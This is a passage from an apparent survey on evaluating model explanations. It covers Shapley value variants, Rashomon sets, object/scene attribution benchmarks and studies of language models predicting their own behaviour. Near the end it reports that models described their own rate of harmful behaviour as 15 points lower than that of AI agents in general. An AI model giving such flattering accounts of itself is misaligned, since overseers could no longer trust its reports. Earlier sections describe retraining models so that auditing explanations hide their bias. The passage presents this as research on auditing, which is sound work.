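A high score is therefore evidence that the attribute predicts the model's outputs, not that the model uses it. Some auditors may care about both. *Use Privacy in Data-Driven Systems* (Datta, Fredrikson and colleagues, 2017) treats using a close substitute for protected information as using the information itself. In one example, a retailer infers from customers' purchases who is pregnant and then advertises baby products to them. The retailer could hide this by also sending the ads to people who are not pregnant and are unlikely to look at them. Receiving an ad would then no longer be associated with pregnancy, even though the retailer still infers who is pregnant.

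Datta and colleagues prove that no definition of such use based only on a model's inputs and outputs can satisfy four reasonable requirements:

- A model uses protected information if that information is an input that affects its output.
- Replacing an input with a calculation that predicts it perfectly doesn't end the use.
- Adding an input that the model ignores makes no difference.
- A model whose inputs are all independent of the protected information doesn't use it.

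Datta and colleagues therefore examine the program itself, looking for an intermediate step whose result is closely associated with the protected information and affects the final output. If home ownership were protected, both A and B would count as using it, because insurance is a perfect substitute. The method would still identify the line of code responsible in each, which AXE can't do. But the auditor needs access to the code, and they assume that the company isn't trying to evade detection.

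### Two versions of the Shapley value

SHAP users face the same choice between realistic inputs and a model's internal workings. To calculate what each feature adds, SHAP needs a value $v(S)$ for the model's output when only the features in $S$ are known. There are two common ways to fill in the rest:

$$v_{\text{int}}(S) = \mathbb{E}\big[f(x_S, X_{\bar S})\big], \qquad v_{\text{obs}}(S) = \mathbb{E}\big[f(X) \mid X_S = x_S\big].$$

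The interventional version keeps the known features and draws the others, $X_{\bar S}$, from the whole dataset, even if the combination never occurs. The observational version uses conditional removal, so it averages only over realistic cases. Many papers call the two versions marginal and conditional. With two features, the Shapley value of the first is the average of what it adds alone and what it adds to the second:

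$$\phi_1 = \tfrac12\big[v(1) - v(\emptyset)\big] + \tfrac12\big[v(1,2) - v(2)\big].$$

*Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019) works through a model like A, which outputs the first of two features that are always equal. The output is 1 for an insured homeowner and ½ on average. In the observational version, we can infer from someone's insurance that they own a home, so $v(2) = 1$. In the interventional version, we can't infer ownership from insurance, so $v(2) = ½$. The same calculation for model B gives the rest of the table.

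| Version | Model A: ownership, insurance | Model B: ownership, insurance |
|---|---|---|
| Interventional | ½, 0 | 0, ½ |
| Observational | ¼, ¼ | ¼, ¼ |

The interventional version distinguishes the models because it uses their outputs for uninsured homeowners. The observational version uses only realistic inputs, so it gives the same explanation for both models.

When features are correlated but not identical, the difference is a matter of degree. Rozenfeld (2024), in *Causal Analysis of Shapley Values*, gives a formula for linear models with two correlated features. Take the model $f(x) = 2x_1$, which ignores the second feature. Both features have a mean of 0, a variance of 1 and a correlation of $\rho$, and the input is $(1, 1)$. If only feature 2 is known, the expected value of feature 1 is $\rho$, so the expected output is $2\rho$. The observational values are then

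$$\phi_1 = \tfrac12(2 - 0) + \tfrac12(2 - 2\rho) = 2 - \rho, \qquad \phi_2 = \tfrac12(2\rho - 0) + \tfrac12(2 - 2) = \rho.$$

| Correlation | Interventional | Observational for $2x_1$ | Observational for $2x_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2, 0 | 2, 0 | 0, 2 |
| 0.5 | 2, 0 | 1.5, 0.5 | 0.5, 1.5 |
| 0.8 | 2, 0 | 1.2, 0.8 | 0.8, 1.2 |
| 1 | 2, 0 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |

The interventional column is for $2x_1$. The two models' observational explanations become more similar as the correlation between the features increases, and are identical when it reaches 1.

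### Experiments on credit and gene expression

Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, argue that the right version depends on the purpose. They recommend interventional values for explaining a particular model and observational values for learning about the data.

Chen and colleagues first trained a linear model to predict whether people would die within five years, using survey data on 25,535 people. The model used age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference, but not body mass index. Interventional values gave body mass index no importance, while observational values gave it some because it is correlated with features the model used. The researchers suggest that observational values could help reveal when a model depends indirectly on a sensitive feature that its developers removed, though they note that simpler checks of correlation could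 also do so.

Their credit experiment used a logistic regression that predicts whether borrowers on the LendingClub website will default. For each applicant, they ranked the features by Shapley value, then replaced as many as ten of the feature values with the average, one after another. The predicted log odds of default fell much further when they followed the interventional ranking.

The design of the test guarantees this result. In a linear model, setting a feature to its average lowers the log odds by exactly its interventional value, so no other ranking could do better. The experiment confirms that interventional values identify what would change the model's output, but it doesn't show that an applicant could change one feature without affecting others.

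For the second experiment, Chen and colleagues used measurements of 1,000 genes in patients with leukaemia. They simulated a drug response by adding up the activity of 40 randomly chosen genes, plus noise. They then trained a Lasso model, a type of linear regression that tends to use one feature from a correlated group and drop the rest. Observational values ranked more of the 40 causal genes near the top than interventional values did, because they gave credit to correlated genes that the model had dropped.

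The list of 40 genes is a shared reference, which is reasonable here because the aim was to learn about the data. However, observational values can still give importance to a suppressor variable, so they are not purely a description of the data.

The team also found that changing the model could have a similar effect. They trained an Elastic Net, which spreads its coefficients across correlated features, and explained it with interventional values. This recovered more of the 40 genes than explaining the Lasso model with interventional values, and about as many as explaining it with observational values. Training the Elastic Net took seconds, while preparing the observational calculation took six hours on a laptop.

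### Arguments for each version

Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020) consider it an advantage that models with identical outputs on the data get the same observational values (*Shapley explainability on the data manifold*). Suppose a model uses gender, and gender can be worked out exactly from the other features. A developer can replace the gender input with that calculation. The new model has no gender input, so its interventional value for gender is zero, but it gives every real person the same output as before and has the same gender bias.

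They tested a similar case on census data, with a neural network that predicts whether someone earns more than $50,000. They trained it further with a penalty for depending on sex. The new network made the same prediction as the old one for 98.5% of people, but the interventional importance of sex fell to zero. The observational explanations of the two networks stayed similar.

Frye and colleagues also object that a model's outputs on unrealistic inputs can be arbitrary, because training never checked them. *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values* (2023) makes the related point that a model can match the true relationship perfectly on realistic data and still have interventional values very different from those of the true relationship.

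To show that this leads to errors, Frye and colleagues trained models to detect outliers in artificial data with 20 features. In each outlier, the first five features broke the usual pattern. The models classified every case correctly, but interventional explanations failed to rank those five features highest in a quarter of cases with little noise and two-thirds of cases with the most noise. Observational explanations made far fewer errors. However, the reference came from how the data were generated, so the blame problem applies. A perfectly accurate model might still have used some of the other 15 features, for instance by comparing them with the first five.

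Janzing and colleagues argue for the interventional version on causal grounds. However features are related in the world, the numbers entered into a model cause its output. An explanation should therefore show how the output changes when those numbers change, and a feature the model doesn't use should get zero. *The Explanation Game* (2019) illustrates the alternative with a moving company whose model hires every man and nobody else. SHAP gave a male applicant's ability to lift heavy objects as much credit as his sex, although the model didn't use lifting ability. Someone reading that explanation could easily underestimate the discrimination.

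Rozenfeld adds that the observational version treats correlations as causes. He accepts that the interventional version can create impossible people, such as a child under 16 with a driving licence, but considers this a practical problem that researchers can reduce.

Giving credit to a feature the model doesn't use can also expose discrimination. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) gives the example of redlining, in which lenders exclude an ethnic group by refusing loans in certain neighbourhoods. Observational Shapley values can give ethnicity some credit for these refusals even if the model uses only the address. The paper calls the choice between versions of Shapley values a "catch-22".

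Yeh, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Threading the Needle of On and Off-Manifold Value Functions for Shapley Explanations*, tried to combine the advantages of both kinds of value function. They showed that observational values can also be manipulated by changing the model's outputs for rare inputs. Their alternative multiplies the model's output for each combination of features by that combination's probability. In an experiment on census data, they altered a biased network while preserving its predictions for over 99% of test cases. The importance assigned to sex fell sharply under the existing versions but hardly changed under theirs.

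Their version can't distinguish models A and B either. If we compare an insured homeowner with a baseline applicant who has neither a home nor insurance, the two mixed combinations have zero probability, so they contribute nothing, whatever the models output for them. The full combination has a probability of ½ and an output of 1, so it contributes ½, which the two features share equally. Ownership and insurance therefore each get ¼ in both models.

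Researchers still disagree about which version is standard. *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (2026) reports that recent releases of widely used SHAP software use the interventional version by default. *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) describes the observational version as standard. In *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026), a study of how useful explanations are to people, analysts found a third version the clearest. This version draws every missing feature independently, which makes impossible combinations even more common.

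### When the difference between the models matters

As long as every homeowner is insured and nobody else is, replacing model A with model B changes neither who gets a loan nor any bias against a group. For someone who cares only about these outcomes, an explanation that distinguishes the models adds nothing.

The difference can matter even then if someone has a right to know the reasons for a decision, as applicants do when a US lender refuses them credit. The lender should tell an applicant with neither a home nor insurance that it refused them for not owning a home if it used model A, or for not being insured if it used model B.

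The models' decisions also diverge once the features are no longer correlated. If insurers withdraw from an area that often floods, homeowners there lose their cover, and model B starts to refuse them while model A continues to approve them. The old data can't show which model will be more accurate for these applicants.

Machine-learning researchers call this problem underspecification. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) use the term for training that leaves such choices open. *Predicting is not Understanding* (2022) describes a way to expose the problem by training several models that perform similarly on familiar data but behave differently on unfamiliar data. It concludes that accuracy on familiar data does not reliably predict which model will do best elsewhere. Good performance on one unfamiliar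 dataset is no guarantee either, because it may be accidental.

AXE could separate A and B once uninsured homeowners appeared in the data, but by then model B would have refused them. If these homeowners made up 100 of 1,000 applicants, the feature each model uses would still score 1.0, and the other would score about 0.9.

To find the difference earlier, the lender would have to examine the models' code or test them on applicants unlike any in its records. Testing them on an uninsured homeowner would be more useful than testing them on a child with a driving licence, because a model's output for such a child is unlikely ever to affect anyone.

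## Can explanations be tested by comparing one model with another?

If the lender examined the code, it would find that model A uses home ownership and model B uses home insurance. It could then run an explainer on both models and check whether it assigns more importance to ownership for A than for B. This tests the explainer without a reference explanation, because the lender only needs to know which model relies more on ownership.

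Interventional Shapley values pass this test, whereas observational ones fail because they give ownership the same importance in both models. But the test is no use to an auditor who doesn't know how either model works.

### Networks that recognise objects or scenes

Yang and Kim (2019), in *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance*, built two networks to test explanations by comparing models. They pasted ten kinds of object, such as dogs and backpacks, into photographs of ten kinds of scene, such as bedrooms and bamboo forests, making 1,000 images for every combination. They trained one network to name the object and another to name the scene, then removed the object or the scene from the images to confirm which one each network used.

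| Network | Accuracy on full images | Object removed | Scene removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names the object | 91.1% | 9.7% | 93.1% |
| Names the scene | 94.0% | 95.5% | 9.8% |

Random guessing among ten classes would be right 10% of the time. The object pixels are therefore essential to the first network and slightly harmful to the second, so an explainer should assign them more importance for the first network.

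To measure this, Yang and Kim rescale each explanation so that its values run from 0 to 1, average the values over the object's pixels, and then average over all correctly classified images. If $G(f)$ is the result for network $f$, then

$$\text{model contrast score} = G(f_{\text{object}}) - G(f_{\text{scene}}).$$

An explainer that gives the object an average importance of 0.6 in the first network and 0.2 in the second scores $0.6 - 0.2 = 0.4$. One that gives the object an average importance of 1 in every model scores $1 - 1 = 0$, although it would have had a perfect score against a shared reference.

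TCAV scored highest. It measures how sensitive a network is to a concept the researcher defines with example images. Grad-CAM was a close second, and SmoothGrad scored higher than the remaining explainers, including plain gradients and Integrated Gradients.

Yang and Kim also made a graded version with ten scene-classifying networks. In the first network's training images, dogs appeared only in bamboo forests, so the network could identify that scene by the dog. For the second, dogs appeared in two kinds of scene, and so on up to the tenth, where they appeared in every kind and didn't help tell scenes apart. The importance of the dog should therefore fall from the first network to the tenth. TCAV and Grad-CAM followed this trend most closely. The explanations from Guided Backprop, a gradient method that passes only positive signals back through the network, barely changed, and the dog's edges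 were visible in all of them.

The networks fall into two groups instead of the graded scale the design suggests. When the researchers removed the dog from pictures of bamboo forests, accuracy fell by 14 to 21 percentage points in the first six networks and by at most 2 points in the last four. Within the first six, the drop did not shrink steadily from one network to the next. An explainer could therefore follow the trend well just by separating the two groups.

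The ten graded networks are closer to being equally accurate models than the original pair is. All ten classify scenes, while the original pair has one network that classifies objects and one that classifies scenes. Each of the ten correctly classified between 92% and 98% of the images of bamboo forests with a dog in them.

The researchers know which network relies more on the object, but not by how much. Suppose an accurate explanation would give the object an importance of 0.8 in one network and 0.5 in the other, for a score of 0.3. An explainer that exaggerated the difference by giving values of 1 and 0 would score 1. A score near zero is good evidence that an explainer misses the difference, but among explainers that detect it, the one with the highest score may not be the most accurate.

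The ranking also changes when inputs to a single network are compared. Yang and Kim checked whether explainers gave a pasted object less importance than the part of the scene it covered, as they should for the network that classifies scenes. Plain gradients did nearly as well as any method on this test, despite their low model contrast score.

### A range of importance instead of one reference

Researchers can also compare all the good models they can find, without building any to order. Fisher, Rudin and Dominici, who gave the definition of the Rashomon set used earlier, proposed this in *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful* (2018). They measure how much a model relies on feature $j$ by shuffling that feature's values among the cases:

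$$\text{reliance}_j(f) = \frac{\text{loss of } f \text{ after shuffling feature } j}{\text{loss of } f}.$$

A value of 1 means that shuffling does not increase the model's error. Model class reliance is the range from the lowest to the highest value among all models in the Rashomon set.

Suppose the lender has records of 1,000 past borrowers and knows who repaid. Half own homes and half are insured, and ownership and insurance match for all but 20 borrowers. Model A misclassifies 100 borrowers and model B misclassifies 104. If the ownership column is shuffled, model A approves a random half of the borrowers and misclassifies 500 on average, so its reliance on ownership is $500/100 = 5$. Model B ignores that column, so its reliance on ownership is 1.

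| | Errors | Reliance on ownership | Reliance on insurance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 100 | 5.0 | 1.0 |
| Model B | 104 | 1.0 | 4.8 |
| Range | | 1.0 to 5.0 | 1.0 to 4.8 |

If these are the only models considered, a tolerance of one percentage point includes both in the set and gives the ranges in the last row. With a tolerance of 0.2 points, only model A qualifies, and each range shrinks to a single value.

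If the lower end of the range is well above 1, every good model needs the feature, so a shared reference can fairly include it. Here the lower end is 1 for both features, so a reference that included either one would be wrong for one of the models.

The ranges describe the set of models and can't show which feature a particular model uses. They also don't show how features substitute for each other, so a reader can't tell from the last row alone whether some good model uses neither feature.

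Finding the ends of the range is difficult when there are too many good models to list. *Practical Attribution Guidance for Rashomon Sets* (Li, Deng and Barnard, AISTATS 2026) presents a method for this. The method starts from one good model and searches outwards for others within the tolerance, aiming for a small collection with varied explanations. It works with any type of model and any measure of loss. On one synthetic and five real datasets, it found ranges at least as wide as those from exhaustive methods, with up to about 100 times fewer models. Such a search can miss the most extreme models, so the true range may be wider than the one it finds.

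### Merging explanations into a consensus

Another response to conflicting explanations is to merge them. Averaging the interventional explanations of models A and B for an insured homeowner gives

$$\tfrac12\left[(\tfrac12, 0) + (0, \tfrac12)\right] = (\tfrac14, \tfrac14).$$

This average is the same as the observational explanation of either model. It correctly shows that both features are related to the decision, but the lender can no longer see that model A ignores insurance and model B ignores ownership. If researchers used the average as a reference, it would have the same fault as any other shared reference.

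A consensus can still show some of the variation. *Which Explanation Should be Selected* (2024) describes MAMCR, a framework that combines several explainers and a Rashomon set of 200 models but still reports a range of importance for each feature. Its suggested order of features led to better-performing models than the orders from existing methods. This result supports using MAMCR to learn about the task, but not to check an explanation of one model.

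### Language models that predict their own answers

Language models can answer questions about their own behaviour and that of other models, so researchers can compare the two sets of answers. In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) gave a model a prompt and asked about a property of the answer it would give, such as the second character or whether the answer would be an even number. The model had to reply without first writing out the answer.

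They fine-tuned (trained further) each model on 30,000 examples of its own behaviour, and a second model on the same number of examples of the first model's behaviour. If the first model relied only on what it had learned from the examples, the second should predict the first model's behaviour equally well. The table shows both models' accuracy on kinds of question that neither had seen in training.

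| Model making the prediction | Predicting Llama 70B | Predicting GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B | 48.5% | 36.6% |
| GPT-4o | 31.8% | 49.4% |

On average, a model's advantage in predicting itself is

$$\frac{48.5 + 49.4 - 31.8 - 36.6}{2} = 14.75 \text{ points}.$$

Testing both directions rules out two simpler explanations. A model that was better at prediction in general would have higher numbers across its whole row, and a model that was easier to predict would have higher numbers down its whole column. Neither would produce an advantage on the diagonal, where each model predicts itself. GPT-4o's accuracy in predicting Llama levelled off at 35.2%, so more training didn't close the gap.

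The advantage disappeared when the models had to predict whether hints or follow-up questions such as "Are you sure?" would change Llama's answer. Llama was right 74.5% of the time and GPT-4o 76.5%. The models also failed to beat a simple baseline when predicting properties of their own longer answers, such as the sentiment of a film review. Researchers who want to explain a model's decisions usually care more about influences such as hints and follow-up questions than about the second character of an answer.

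Researchers also disagree about how to interpret an advantage when one appears. *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025) points out that, even without introspection, a model may predict its own outputs better than another's because the two models had different training data or learn in different ways.

### Explanations written by another model

Binder and colleagues' models made predictions but did not explain them. Researchers can test a model's explanation by checking whether people or other models predict the model better after reading it, as in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026). Better predictions alone don't show that the explanation describes the model. Suppose a model's explanation for a diabetes diagnosis is that the patient's glucose was high. Reading this will help anyone predict almost any competent model's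 diagnoses of similar patients. An explanation that helps readers predict two models equally well may describe only the task.

*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* includes a control for this. The researchers replaced each model's explanation with one from a model in a different family, such as GPT-5 or Claude 4.5, that had given the same answer to the same question. They then measured how well other models could predict the original model's answer to a related question, using the score

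$$\frac{\text{accuracy with explanation} - \text{accuracy without}}{1 - \text{accuracy without}}.$$

This is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers. The comparison used seven datasets, on subjects such as heart disease, income and moral dilemmas, and three models from each of five families. The last column, which is not in the paper, divides the third column by the second.

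| Model family | Own explanation | Another model's explanation | Difference, in points | Share of the benefit that remains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% | 3.0 | 91% |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% | 1.7 | 95% |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% | 4.3 | 88% |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% | 2.3 | 93% |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% | 2.7 | 92% |

A model's own explanation did better than another model's in every family, and all five differences were statistically significant. But about nine-tenths of the benefit remained when the explanation came from another model. The difference in correct predictions is also small. In one experiment with Qwen3-32B, the predicting models were right 73.2% of the time without an explanation, so a gain of 3 points on this score adds about $0.03 \times 26.8 = 0.8$ percentage points of accuracy, or less than one extra correct prediction in 100.

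The average could be this small even if the explanations are good, because two models that give the same answer for the same reasons should have interchangeable explanations. The test can show a large difference only where the models reach their answers in different ways. In one such example from the researchers, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both predicted that an employee would soon leave their job. GPT-5.2 emphasised the employee's short time at the company, while Claude cited low pay, a junior position, age and education.

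The researchers then described a similar employee who had more education and had worked there longer. This time the two models gave different answers. All five predicting models predicted a model's answer correctly after reading that model's explanation, and incorrectly after reading the other model's.

Part of the advantage may come from the reasoning that many models write before they answer, since only the model that wrote it can consult it when explaining itself. But the Gemma models do not write such reasoning, and their own explanations still had an advantage of 1.7 points.

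### Training models to explain themselves

Larger differences have appeared after training. In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B to explain Qwen3-8B. In one task, Qwen answered multiple-choice questions that included a hint such as "Hint: A". The explaining model had to say whether Qwen's answer would change without the hint, and what it would change to. The researchers then checked these explanations against Qwen's actual answers with the hint removed.

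Qwen's explanations of itself were completely correct 83.4% of the time, compared with 58.1% for Llama's explanations of Qwen. In a second task, the models predicted the effect of replacing part of Qwen's internal activity with its activity on a different sentence. Qwen was right 64.0% of the time and Llama 54.1%. Before training, Qwen scored 8.9% on the first task and 5.0% on the second.

*Would this change your answer?* tested nearly the same pair of models on a much wider range of behaviour and found no advantage. The researchers looked for surprising responses to real users' prompts, then edited the prompts to find the cause. In one case, Gemma-3-27B misstated the range of a short computer function in 26 of 30 responses. When the researchers renamed the function's inputs from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the model made the mistake in only 1 of 30.

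They trained Qwen and Llama to predict whether such edits would change a model's behaviour, using the same 23,944 examples to train both predictors for each model being predicted. Each model predicted the other's behaviour as well as the other predicted its own. The researchers are unsure why their result differs from Li and colleagues' result. They suggest that a model's advantage in predicting itself may be fragile, or that a model must first learn a great deal about its general behaviour before any special information about itself can help.

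Other findings are also mixed. In *Introspective Coupling* (2026), a trained model explained its own current behaviour better than a second trained model did. *Me, Myself, and π* (2026) reports that leading models have information about their own behaviour that an outsider lacks, but that this advantage doesn't readily carry over from one model or task to another. In *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling*, Zeng, Assis and Wang (2026) improved how well three families of models answered questions about themselves. They concluded from tests across models that the improvement need not come from special access to the models' internal processes.

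Zeng and colleagues also control for how often a behaviour occurs by measuring how much a model improves on a simple rule, such as always predicting no change. Without this control, a model whose answers rarely change could score well by following that rule, much as a useless explanation can get a high AXE score when nearly all of a model's outputs are the same.

An advantage for a model's own explanations may also reflect similarity. In a third task, Li and colleagues trained models to describe which kinds of text activated particular internal features of Llama-3.1-8B. A language model scored the descriptions out of 100 by comparing them with existing labels.

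| Model giving the description | Score |
|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B itself | 76.2 |
| Llama-3-8B, its predecessor | 77.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a version trained to follow instructions | 77.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 70.3 |

Both closely related models did as well as the model itself. Li and colleagues attribute the differences to how closely the explaining model's internal activity resembles that of the model it explains. A comparison across models may therefore fail to distinguish two very similar ones, such as two networks that differ only in their random starting weights. Yet experiments on Rashomon sets have found that such networks can rely on different features.

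### Knowledge of language models in general

A language model can also seem to describe itself when it is drawing on general knowledge of how language models behave. Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, examined this in 12 models with nine sets of behavioural tests. One set used questions from different academic subjects to measure how often a model abandons a correct answer when a user objects. The models saw the exact test questions and estimated how often they would behave this way. Blandfort and Pawar compared these estimates with several alternatives.

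| Source of the estimate | Average correlation with the model's measured behaviour |
|---|---|
| The model, asked about itself | 0.24 |
| The model, asked about capable AI agents in general | 0.28 |
| Other models, each asked about itself, averaged | 0.35 |
| Other models' measured behaviour, averaged | 0.53 |

Asking a model about itself was no better for predicting its behaviour than asking about AI agents in general. The last two rows have an advantage, because averaging several estimates removes some of their random error. It is fairer to compare one model's estimates of itself with the behaviour of each model in turn. Those estimates had a correlation of 0.27 with that model's own behaviour and 0.25 with the behaviour of others.

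The models differed in ways that accurate estimates could have captured. Only about 4% of the reliably measurable variation was specific to the model on tests of which subjects a model finds hard, compared with up to about 97% on tests of whether models follow a company's policies while carrying out tasks. A failure to find self-knowledge is therefore stronger evidence that the models lack it on the policy tests, although the models could see only the start of those longer tasks when they made their estimates.

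Models also gave more flattering estimates when the question named them. When Blandfort and Pawar described a situation only in general terms, models estimated their own rate of harmful behaviour to be 15 percentage points lower on average than the rate for AI agents in general.

Blandfort and Pawar suggest that training might work better for narrow questions because a network computes its answer to a short prompt when it reads that prompt, so training can teach it to report something about the answer. It doesn't compute in any single step how often it behaves a certain way across many situations. This would fit the strong results on hints in multiple-choice questions and the failures on long answers, but it doesn't easily explain why Llama was no better than GPT-4o at predicting when a hint or follow-up question would change Llama's own answer.
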